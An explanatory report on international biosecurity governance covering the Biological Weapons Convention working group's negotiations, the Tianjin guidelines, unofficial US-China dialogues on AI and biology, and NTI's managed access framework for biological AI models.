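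Governments disagree about who should pay. India's delegate recalled that members' contributions to the fund were originally going to be compulsory, and that negotiators made them voluntary in search of consensus. The fund would therefore depend on donors. The Netherlands wanted it to accept money from outside the membership, including from the European Union, and warned that the Netherlands was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. On 18 August the United States opposed accepting money from anyone but member states, while every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors.

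The dispute over export controls is older and harder to resolve. Article III of the treaty forbids members to help anyone obtain biological weapons, so exporting countries license sales of sensitive equipment and sometimes refuse them. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals, which they see as restricting the peaceful exchange that Article X promises. Exporters insist on their sovereign right to judge whether a sale could contribute to a weapon. The two sides had the same dispute throughout the protocol talks that ended in 2001.

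Meyer asked India to look for a compromise, and Norway later joined India in leading a small group. India's draft borrowed wording from earlier Review Conferences and from the CWC. India's delegate said the text conveyed the idea of restrictions by "keeping it vague" and not naming particular measures. On the last day in August, delegates accepted a paragraph about limits on transfers, after rewriting it to recall what previous conferences had said. They also accepted one of its two sub-paragraphs.

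Governments can more easily accept wording they have accepted before. But they can still interpret it differently, so the cooperation body may have to deal with the same disagreements.

### What scientists, companies and campaigners can do

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) may attend the working group's public sessions, which the UN also broadcasts online. They can address governments at some meetings, but with lower status than delegations. The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) for the December annual meeting scheduled NGO statements for an "informal session" on the second afternoon.

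Side events give outsiders more time. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, listed twelve for the August session, most of them at lunchtime. Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security organised a briefing on mirror biology, the study of mirror-image versions of the molecules, and perhaps one day the organisms, of known life. The UN's disarmament research institute brought in speakers from the biotechnology industry. On 20 August the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, an NGO, scheduled a 45-minute event with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on what current AI systems can and cannot do in biology.

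AI developers were therefore on site, which they had not been for the WHO consultations of 2020 and 2021. But they had no part in the drafting, and no delegate had to respond to what they said. Another event that day offered lessons from existing scientific advisory bodies, including the one for chemical weapons. A day earlier, the small group on science had settled how the BWC's own body would report.

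Independent observers also keep a public record. Guthrie's reports appear daily during meetings, in a BioWeapons Prevention Project series that began in 2006. Few delegations have an institutional memory that long, because diplomats change posts every few years. Before the 2022 conference, several people and organisations put considerable effort into teaching diplomats how scientific advice works. By February 2026, Guthrie estimated, perhaps only a handful of the delegates in the room had received this teaching.

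From Wednesday 19 August, most of the negotiation moved into small closed groups. Observers heard only what each group's leader later told the formal session, which was sometimes just that there had been slight progress. They could no longer follow which government objected to a phrase, or why. But the closed groups reached agreements that the public sessions had not, including the one on annual reports.

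Five of these groups were active that Wednesday, and several delegations had only one person available most of the time. Some smaller delegations said privately that they could not keep up. They could still object to a text when it came back to the formal session, but others had already written it by then. In February, delegates had also held informal consultations from eight to ten in the evening. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the EU paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend in August, though this did not necessarily give each delegation more people.

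The new body would be fairly closed. Under the 2025 draft, its experts would meet in private, and most observers would need the chair's written permission to attend and could give their views only in writing. Committee members could come from universities, research institutions, biological companies and defence organisations. AI companies are not on that list, so joining a temporary working group would probably be the easiest way for them to take part.

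The same draft would give large donors better access to the cooperation body. A company, foundation or NGO that supplied at least 20 per cent of the fund's target budget would be invited to observe its steering group, with the right to speak. Some delegates worried in February that this would give donors too much influence, while others feared that donors would stay away without it.

### The argument over consensus

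Critics of the consensus rule object that it gives every government a veto. Guthrie wrote in February that just a few delegations were holding up progress, partly by keeping to old positions out of inertia. By August he had identified Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions, though the United States stood alone on the choice of experts and on outside donors. The rule also rewards delay, because a government that likes the present arrangements can keep them by declining to agree.

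Defenders of consensus regard it as the foundation of cooperation between states. The BWC has no means of forcing a government to act, so a decision achieves little if important members reject it. A majority could have outvoted the United States on geographical representation, but it would then have needed American money and experts for the body it had created. Consensus also makes rivals deal with each other. On the last day in August, both Iran and the United States asked for more time to study a text on confidence-building measures, the information that members exchange to show they are keeping to the treaty. They accepted a revised version that afternoon.

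The argument for a veto is stronger for decisions that would place duties on a state than for scientific advice, which governments may disregard. Some delegates nevertheless want the experts to work by consensus. The 2025 draft softens this by having the experts' reports include minority views, so that an expert can disagree without blocking a finding. Without that provision, a committee could end up reporting only what the most cautious government's nominee would accept.

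The need for consensus could also stop the body if the Review Conference failed to agree on its members or themes, and the next conference would be five years away. The Review Conference could pass the decision to the annual meeting, as it did in 2016 when it could not agree on a programme of work. The following year's meeting agreed on one. Many delegates want to give the annual meeting such powers permanently, while others want to reserve them for the Review Conference.

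The renewal rule also affects whether a single government could end the body. In February, some delegates wanted the body to continue until a Review Conference decided to end it, which would prevent one government from shutting it down alone. In August, delegates provisionally agreed that each Review Conference would decide whether to renew the body's mandate. They left open whether that decision would require consensus. If it does, any one government could end the body by refusing to renew it.

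### The tenth session

The working group's tenth session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report and the outcome still open. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He also asked governments to give the new bodies enough people and money. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported his complaint that the treaty still lacks both bodies and a way to verify compliance.

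The venue may also have made the work harder in December. UNODA scheduled that session for the temporary building used for other recent sessions. In August, delegates had several small meeting rooms one floor below the main hall, and according to CBW Events, these probably made the closed groups more effective than they would have been in the temporary building.

If delegates adopt the report, the 2027 Review Conference could create both bodies. Meyer has looked for ways for that conference to put some of the decisions into effect at once instead of waiting for the next one in 2032. The report would also start a new round of talks on verification and encourage governments to run trial inspections with industry, as chemical negotiators did in the 1980s.

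If they fail, Bencini expects the damage to go beyond a delay. On his last working day in Geneva in August, he told delegates he was optimistic but that the whole process risked "imploding", because governments would not repeat four years of work. Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might be better for strengthening controls on biological weapons. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans their use, because its remit would cover investigations of alleged attacks and scientific advice to support them. That treaty has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance a science body against a cooperation body, but countries that care most about cooperation would have less reason to support it.

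## The Tianjin guidelines and unofficial dialogues with Chinese experts

Scientists and former officials from China, the United States and other countries have also written biosecurity texts together outside formal diplomacy. They often do this through unofficial "Track 2" dialogues, in which experts meet without speaking for their governments. Governments cannot veto these texts and do not have to follow them. Since 2021, such groups have produced ethical guidelines for biologists, 20 recommendations to governments on AI and biology, and a joint statement by an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation.

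### How the Tianjin guidelines came about

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists grew out of a model code that China and Pakistan proposed to the BWC's Eighth Review Conference in 2016. Scholars at Tianjin University had developed the code. From January 2021 the university's biosafety centre revised it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. About 20 experts reviewed drafts at two online workshops that April and May, and the network endorsed the guidelines in July. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, the scientists who drafted the text stayed in close contact with the Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department throughout.

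China's ambassador to the United Nations then circulated the guidelines to the General Assembly on his government's instructions. Zhang (2021) told the secretary-general in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* that scientists from 21 countries had taken part in the discussions.

Under the ten principles, scientists should use biology for peaceful purposes, obey the relevant laws and remember that their work could help someone develop a weapon. They should protect the people and animals they study, consider biosecurity at every stage of a project, and receive regular training in ethics. Before publishing research, scientists and journals should weigh its benefits against the possible harm. Scientists should also explain their work to the public and cooperate across borders, including on responses to biological threats. One principle covers institutions,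 including funders and regulators, which should monitor risks and make sure nobody uses their expertise or equipment to cause harm.

The guidelines are hard to object to, partly because they leave the difficult judgements to the reader. They tell scientists to "strike a balance" when they publish, but offer no test for when a finding is too dangerous to release. They do not list experiments that need special review, and they do not mention AI, although one principle covers the misuse of biological data. They invite scientists, institutions and governments to incorporate "elements" of the text into their own rules. The drafters chose this flexibility so that a university in a country with no law on dual-use research could use the guidelines as easily as one with detailed rules. It also lets an institution say it follows them after changing very little.

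The InterAcademy Partnership offers the Tianjin guidelines in all six official UN languages. The Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership on infectious disease, links to them in its *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). This suggests that specialists know the guidelines, but it is much weaker evidence of influence than a laboratory changing its rules because of them. The guidelines did not make anyone responsible for tracking such changes.

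### Endorse, acknowledge or take note

In *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, Cicero, Yuan and colleagues (2022), one of whom had helped draft the guidelines, asked that year's Review Conference to endorse them. The United States also argued for endorsement.

By December 2025, three years later, the United States had changed its position. The BWC working group's draft report contained a paragraph endorsing the guidelines, and the American delegation said it could not accept the paragraph unless it also mentioned others. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) gives this as an example of how political change at home alters what a country says in Geneva. The objection has some merit, because endorsing a single code may seem to favor it over the alternatives, but delegates could have addressed this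 by naming several.

By August 2026 the draft only "acknowledged" the guidelines. On the first day of that session the United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Russia indicated that it disagreed. Iran suggested that the working group "take note" of the guidelines instead. China's delegate pointed out that an earlier version had said "endorse" and that "acknowledge" was as far as China could go. CBW Events reported no decision on the sentence that week.

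The choice of verb affects the guidelines' standing but would make little difference in a laboratory, since they would remain voluntary whichever verb was used. Endorsing a document means approving of it, while in UN usage taking note of one implies neither approval nor disapproval. An endorsement by the BWC's members could help a university official persuade colleagues to adopt the guidelines.

Endorsing the guidelines would also bring China some credit. In 2021 the South China Morning Post described them as the product of an effort led by China and Pakistan, and reported that a senior Chinese diplomat had presented them in Geneva amid tension with the United States over the origins of COVID-19. Johns Hopkins had helped write the text, but it was named after a Chinese city and Chinese diplomats promoted it. This association with China may have contributed to the American reversal, though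 the recorded objection was only to singling out one code.

### From military AI to biology

The 20 recommendations came from a group that worked on military AI before it turned to biology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, runs a dialogue on military AI with INHR, an American-registered organisation with a branch in Geneva. Participants have included retired generals, diplomats, technical specialists and business people from 13 countries, among them China, the United States, Russia and India.

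DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes what appears to be the same dialogue but doesn't name its organisers. A former senior American official recalled that the Chinese participants first wanted to agree on broad principles, while the Americans used role-play to argue for more detail. In one exercise, one imaginary country's weapon killed another's pilot because the weapon's algorithm had gone wrong. The participants realised that if relations were tense, nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the country that owned the weapon could show how carefully it had tested it.

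Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, said the two sides also misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. The participants then moved on to testing and evaluating military AI. After nearly two years they produced 22 model practices, which CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises. One is that governments should consider standards for investigating serious incidents.

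The former official told DefenseScoop that advances in software for analysing proteins and chemical compounds had led the group to take up biology and chemistry. In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. In 2025 its members also met specialists at the AI for Good summit and a BWC meeting in Geneva, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They took part as individuals.

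INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (December 2025) covers only dangers that could have a global impact, whether from general-purpose or biological AI models. Its 20 recommendations fall into four groups.

| Subject | Number | Examples of what governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness and training | 3 | Encourage investors to make biosecurity training a condition of funding for AI start-ups |
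| Safety testing and industry practice | 8 | Require regular tests for the most dangerous abilities; involve companies in planning new rules |
| National governance | 5 | Name one agency as the technical contact point; set policies for synthesis screening |
| International cooperation | 4 | Share information about threats; consider a way to give BWC members scientific advice |

The recommendations on testing are the most practical. Governments should examine how AI models work together with robots and other software, since testing a model alone can miss what the combination can do. When a model proposes something dangerous, testers should not make it in a laboratory just to see whether it works. If testers need laboratory evidence, the group suggests safer substitute experiments.

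The group was more cautious about openly released models. It asked governments to consider when regulation "might be appropriate", and gave the example of limiting publication of the weights of certain models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Its advice on the BWC came late and mostly adds support for an existing plan, because member states had been designing a scientific advisory body since 2022.

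Agreeing on new definitions can take years, a difficulty the document avoided by borrowing existing ones. It took "biosafety" and "biosecurity" from WHO, extending biosecurity to cover the theft or misuse of model weights, and adapted "general-purpose AI model" from the European Union's AI Act. It stated that these definitions applied only within the document. In October 2025, Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust*, a commentary on military AI, reported that American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue still had not finalised a shared glossary of AI terms.

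Fourteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including the Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres that had worked on the 2021 guidelines, which the new text cites as a precedent. Other endorsers include a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University, the United Service Institution of India, the American Council on Strategic Risks, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in China and Singapore. No leading AI developer endorsed them, although several of the measures would apply to such companies. INHR has another version, undated but apparently later, with 15 endorsers. It adds AI Safety Asia and Pour Demain, which works in Belgium and Switzerland, and omits St Petersburg State University, the only Russian endorser, without explanation.

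CNAS, one of the dialogue's two hosts, is not on either list. Its experts helped draft the recommendations, but the think tank has a policy of not endorsing texts as an institution, so its absence does not suggest that it disagreed. INHR warns that not every participant necessarily agrees with all of the recommendations. INHR thanks Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, for funding the military AI dialogue.

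### The joint statement by NTI and a Chinese association

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has its own dialogue with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). American and Chinese experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations met in Beijing in November 2025. The two co-chairs signed NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which came out in February.

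The statement makes seven calls on "the international community". It urges countries to cooperate against the misuse of biology by non-state actors, assess new risks together and invest in technical safeguards for AI used in biology. It also urges them to support experts in writing joint standards for overseeing dual-use research, and to keep training younger biosecurity specialists.

The other two calls are more specific. One is for mandatory screening of synthesis orders and customers, though "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", which would let China and the United States write quite different rules. The other is for national and international frameworks against mirror-image organisms, or mirror life, which the signatories reaffirm "should never be created". Diplomatic texts are seldom that absolute, but this wording was easier to write because nobody has yet made such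 an organism, so no laboratory or company has to give one up.

The statement commits its two signatories to very little, with no deadline, budget or joint project. It addresses its calls to the international community as a whole, so no particular government has a task either. When NTI announced the statement, it said the two organisations would keep convening the dialogue.

The text mentions neither the BWC nor state biological weapons programmes, which is surprising given that an arms-control association signed it. Terrorists are a convenient subject for Chinese and American experts, who can discuss them without accusing each other's governments or asking anyone to open a military laboratory. INHR goes a little further in its recommendations, asking governments to reaffirm the norm against creating biological weapons and to strengthen the BWC. Focusing on terrorists makes some practical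 sense, since RAND expects access controls to work best against individuals and small groups, but it leaves out states, the attackers with the most resources.

### Do unofficial talks lead to official ones?

Supporters of unofficial dialogue say it prepares the way for governments. R. David Edelman, a former American official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security led by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he argues that experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. Officials also rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study, but they can take what they find useful from the experts' work and ignore the rest.

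Unofficial dialogues work only if their ideas reach officials. The American participants in the Thailand meeting met Pentagon staff beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that former officials could brief their old colleagues "over a beer", and hoped that the Chinese participants did something similar.

The same participant said that the November 2023 summit between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping probably would not have produced results on AI without unofficial talks. The claim is plausible, since unofficial groups had been discussing military AI for years by then. But it comes from someone who took part in such talks, and AI was so prominent by 2023 that the two leaders might have taken it up anyway.

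The summit led to the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November the presidents agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this agreement the most significant advance from a process with modest results. Shanahan had said he hoped unofficial talks would inform official ones on subjects including nuclear command.

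The Geneva meeting is a reason not to expect too much of unofficial dialogues. Ryan Hass, a former government official who directs Brookings' China centre, called it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had been meeting for about five years by then. Their work may have helped show which subjects the governments could discuss, but it couldn't replace preparation between officials.

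In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced the start of the dialogue. It is unclear whether the dialogue covers biology. Edelman had heard Chinese experts worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, but he wondered whether the two presidents could discuss something so sensitive. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses a proposal for the two governments to define red lines on biosecurity and other subjects, but concludes that the next phase of talks cannot achieve this.

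The two countries also disagree about where to make rules. China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios telling the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control by international bodies. Experts from both countries can keep working on common measures while their governments argue about this.

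### What the texts can't settle

Experts can't bind their governments, as the Tianjin guidelines show. The US State Department followed the drafting in 2021, and the United States supported endorsement in 2022 but tried to remove the reference in 2026. Johns Hopkins could not hold it to its earlier position. Governments also abandon official negotiations, as the United States did with the BWC protocol in 2001. Once they have ratified a treaty, though, they have legal duties even if they change their minds.

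Participants may also lack independence. DefenseScoop describes the experts in the Thailand talks as having close ties to their governments, and Tianjin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are state institutions. Those ties help make a dialogue useful because they let experts pass ideas to officials, but experts who depend on officials may offer only ideas those officials already like. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a Chinese institution's signature means that its scientists were convinced by an argument or that the government had no objection. A lack of government objection would be weaker evidence about the science, but it might be a better guide to what China would accept in official talks.

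Critics also say that such meetings help foreign intelligence services. The former American official assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and did not mind, because an intelligence report would get their message to Beijing faster. That attitude is riskier in biology, where the information itself can be hazardous. The published texts are safe to circulate because they do not explain how to get around safeguards, but governments would need other, more restricted discussions to judge whether a particular safeguard is good enough.

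Groups also adopt general wording so that all their members can agree to it. According to a 2026 summary from CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, Chinese and European experts discussing AI and international security consistently agreed on two core points: that the risks were urgent and that dialogue should continue. A government could accept both points without doing anything new.

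Chinese and American organisations have twice called for synthesis screening, in INHR's recommendations and in the statement by NTI and CACDA. INHR's recommendations would also cover the makers of benchtop DNA machines. Screening would not require either country to admit foreign inspectors, so each government could make it compulsory under its own laws without waiting for the other to sign a treaty.

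## The AIxBio Global Forum and NTI's managed access framework

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which signed the 2026 joint statement with CACDA, also runs the AIxBio Global Forum, an international forum on AI and biology. Like the unofficial dialogues with Chinese experts, the forum works outside formal diplomacy and cannot bind anyone, but its members include people from AI and DNA companies. NTI's most detailed proposal in this field is its managed access framework, published in January 2026, which sets out who should be able to use which biological AI models and what developers should check first.

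### The forum and its members

NTI recommended such a forum in a 2023 report and held the first meeting online on 10 and 11 April 2024. NTI reported that more than 25 people took part, including staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. One participant said countries without advanced AI should be involved because they would have to invest to gain the benefits, but "the risks will come for free".

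That June, participants met in Cambridge, England, and discussed how to organise the forum. NTI's white paper *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) compared seven existing bodies. One was the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member countries that writes technical standards for air travel. It has the authority the forum lacks, but it takes two years on average to produce a standard, which NTI considered too slow for AI. NTI also doubted that governments would agree to create a new UN body, so it proposed starting outside the UN and perhaps building a "coalition of the willing" among governments later.

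The white paper set a goal of making the forum an independent organisation with its own staff within two to three years, or by mid-2027. In August 2026, NTI was still convening the forum's working groups.

The forum aims to develop a shared understanding of the risks, to produce and spread tools and practices that prevent misuse, and to promote national and global rules. Its first two technical working groups met in September and October 2024, with more than 50 experts between them. Nikki Teran, a consultant to NTI, reported that the group on biological design tools discussed recording how someone had used a tool, so that a DNA supplier could better judge the resulting design. The other group covered risk assessment and upcoming technology.

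NTI says on its web page that the AIxBio Global Forum has more than 25 members, and it names the 19 who wanted to be listed. About half of those listed work in Asia, Africa or Latin America, including Weiwen Zhang of the Tianjin centre that helped write the 2021 guidelines, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and the Nigerian virologist Oyewale Tomori.

Few of the listed members come from industry. Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind is the only one from a leading AI developer, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience is the only one from a DNA supplier. NTI says policymakers take part, but the list includes no serving diplomat or minister. The closest is a member from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder created by the British government. No listed affiliation is in an EU country, Japan or Russia. At least seven members do not appear on the list, so some of these gaps may be smaller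 than they look.

### The statement and the horizon scans

The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (July 2025) lists 40 signatories. They warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, make the worst ones more harmful and weaken defences such as synthesis screening. They thought that without sufficient safeguards, it might become feasible "within the next few years" to design pathogens more dangerous than those in nature. The signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. All signed as individuals, and Anjali Gopal of Anthropic is the only one listed from a leading AI developer.

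The signatories called on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on safeguards, but gave none of them a particular task. NTI made more specific proposals in a press release, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It wanted research funders to consider biosecurity when awarding money, and governments to promote good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. Because these proposals were not in the statement, someone could sign it without supporting regulation. A month later, NTI presented the statement at a side event it advertised as *A Call to Action* (2025), held during the BWC working group's session in Geneva.

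NTI also publishes a survey of the technology every six months. Each one draws on published research and about 10 to 20 experts, and a forum working group reviews the draft, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*. For the first, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, published in March 2026, Teran consulted 21 experts. Some considered genome models such as Evo revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. In the second, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), several experts complained that the field had concentrated on testing models without first deciding how much risk was acceptable. A developer who has not decided this cannot say how to act on a test result.

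### How NTI made the framework

Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, and Greg Butchello of NTI wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). They began with six interviews at organisations that had restricted access to biological data or tools, or considered doing so. One was a US national laboratory with a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the country's population. Its staff run the model for federal agencies and brief them on the results, so the agencies never handle the model. Another was a small foundation that removes known pathogen and toxin sequences from the datasets it shares.

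Many interviewees had judged the risks case by case, with little guidance. Smaller organisations worried about the cost of lawyers, computing and staff to check users. The team with the epidemic model had found few journals willing to publish results from a model that other scientists could not obtain.

Carter and Butchello then interviewed 15 more people about an early version of the framework. They circulated a full draft before an online workshop on 24 September 2025 and asked for comments on each part. More than 30 experts contributed, but Carter and Butchello alone wrote the final text. This let them be specific without negotiating every phrase, though none of the contributors is committed to following the framework.

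Sentinel Bio, a charity, paid for the project. One of its staff contributed to the report and is a member of the forum. All 30 contributors named in the report work for organisations in North America or Europe. This is a weakness, because fair access for researchers elsewhere is one of the framework's two main principles and NTI already had African and Asian experts in its forum.

### Risk levels and ways of giving access

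The other principle is that restrictions should increase with a model's risk. They should also depend on how much of the model a user receives.

A developer can release a full model, meaning its code, training data and weights. Anyone with these and enough computing power can run the model, train it further, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Withholding only the weights offers little protection if a skilled user can afford to repeat the training.

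The developer can instead keep the model on its own computers and let people send it requests through an application programming interface, or API. Users receive the model's answers but not its weights, though some APIs let them train the model further with their own data. The host can screen requests, notice an unusual number or pattern of them, and block users. Because the host keeps this control, Carter and Butchello recommend lighter checks for hosted access than for access to the full model.

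| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns from protein or genome sequences across many forms of life, but nobody has validated it in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
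| 4, high | Learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on what different variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

To choose a level, a developer first considers whether someone could misuse the model, for example to make a toxin more harmful or help a virus escape detection. The framework lists possible misuses for eight types of tool, adapted from a risk index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. Three other features can raise the level: new experimental data, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms.

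These guidelines require judgement and have no numerical thresholds, so two careful developers could place the same model at different levels. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts but recognise that many developers cannot afford one.

A model's apparent risk can also rise after its release. A general genome model may look like the level 2 example until someone tests its designs. According to Teran, Evo's team used the model to design 302 bacterial viruses, of which 16 were viable. If a test like this moves a model up a level, the developer can tighten hosted access, but people who have already downloaded the full model will still have it.

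### What the checks involve

At the first stage, the developer confirms that the user is identifiable and legitimate. Software can check an email address or phone number. The developer also looks for a connection between the user and an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI. Evidence could be an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. If the institution is unfamiliar, the developer can look at its website.

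Users who must give a reason for access face closer checks. The developer might speak to them by video or ask for government identification. It also checks that they belong to the scientific community, for instance by looking at their publications, conference appearances or ORCID record (an online profile that identifies a researcher). A reasonable explanation can make up for missing evidence. Users would also complete training on preventing misuse, if a suitable course exists.

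For the full version of a level 4 model, the developer also verifies the project. It might ask for grant documents, look for evidence that the institution supports or oversees the work, or contact someone else there who knows about it. DNA suppliers often go further with risky orders and ask for signed approval from a biosafety officer.

Licences would limit what users do with a downloaded model. Users could share a level 2 model only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and could not share a level 3 or 4 model at all.

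### One researcher's application

Suppose a researcher at a small, little-known university wants to use the level 3 model in the table. The model works with adeno-associated virus, which doctors commonly use to carry healthy genes into a patient's cells. Some patients are already immune to the virus and may destroy it before it delivers the gene, so she wants a variant that evades their immunity. In a dangerous virus, the same property could let it spread among people who had been immune. The model is unlikely to work on other viruses, which helps explain why it is not at level 4.

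For hosted access, she only needs to show that she is identifiable and legitimate. She gives her university email address, and the developer looks up the university because it is unfamiliar. She does not have to justify her request, although the host can monitor what she asks the model to do.

A researcher who wants the full model so that she can alter its code or reproduce a published result has to explain why she needs it, give stronger proof of her identity and show that she belongs to the scientific community. She does not need grant documents or a colleague to confirm the project, since those checks apply only to full access at level 4. She cannot share the model with a collaborator at another university, who has to apply separately.

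Nearly all of these checks are easier to pass for someone at a famous institution. A researcher at a lesser-known university might not have a staff email address, and the university's website might be poor. She may have published little and lack the money to attend conferences. The framework lets her explain such gaps, but the person reading her explanation decides whether it is reasonable. A developer with few staff may find it easier to refuse her than to investigate, and the framework gives her no right of appeal.

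A scientist at a well-known university who intended to do harm could easily meet the same requirements. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists the difficulty of verifying both identity and intent as one obstacle to this kind of access control. Users may also share their login details. Monitoring could catch some of this misuse, but only when people use the hosted version.

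In a rival proposal, *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026), researchers would apply for access through their institutions. The institution would vouch for each user, much as banks check customers' identities to prevent money laundering, and could lose access for all its users if it repeatedly vouched for people who caused problems. Universities would therefore have a strong reason to check applicants, whom they know better than a software developer does. But if her university were not on the developer's list of trusted institutions, the researcher in the example would need another institution to sponsor her, however good her own record was. Carter and Butchello's framework would suit her better because it allows a developer to consider her individually.

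### Objections about fairness and openness

Some critics object to companies deciding who counts as legitimate. In April 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to users in its trusted access programme. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani civil society group, asked in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) what this would mean for researchers outside Western institutions.

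Carter and Butchello accept that measures of legitimacy are often biased against new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in the Global South. Several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one thought a person should always review the evidence instead of leaving the decision to software. Another contributor wanted free or cheap access for every legitimate user.

Their more ambitious reply is that hosted access can be fairer than open release. A scientist without powerful computers or programming skills cannot do much with downloaded weights, but may be able to use a well-designed website. There is good evidence for the first part of this argument. In *Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption*, Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Google DeepMind, examine AlphaFold, the company's tool for predicting protein structures. They report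 that researchers in low- and middle-income countries remain underrepresented among those who use and develop such tools, even when the tools are free.

The same paper gives reasons to doubt the second part, because unreliable electricity, slow internet and continuing costs can also make cloud services hard to use. Hosted access would help the researcher in the example if her university has a dependable connection and somebody pays for the computing. Carter and Butchello ask funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, which would help with the cost but wouldn't improve her connection.

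Other scientists object that restrictions damage research. They need code, data and weights to check one another's results and build on them, and most journals expect authors to share such material. In *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), Rosetta Commons, a community of protein-design researchers, adds that turning a digital design into a working protein is still the largest barrier to misuse. It also reports that many researchers think the tools help biodefence more than they help attackers.

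Carter and Butchello answer that relatively few models should need the strictest controls, and that developers should treat peer review and reproducing results as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. When NTI released the framework, Jaime Yassif, an adviser to NTI, said managed access could apply "in a targeted way to the most powerful models". These replies address much of the objection if developers keep low-risk models open and answer requests promptly. A scientist who has to wait months for a model, or who fears a refusal, will still choose an open one.

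Open alternatives are also the main threat to the framework's effectiveness. According to Teran, researchers released an open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3 six months after the original, achieving comparable abilities with a quarter of the computing power. One developer's restrictions may therefore delay access by only a few months if another releases a similar model to everyone. But that delay could still help if governments and DNA suppliers use it to improve their defences.

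Managed access also makes the technology harder to oversee. Teran points out that when companies keep their best models private, outsiders know less about what the models can do. Some scientists may also be reluctant to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation because of what they study. Others warned that foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the American government.

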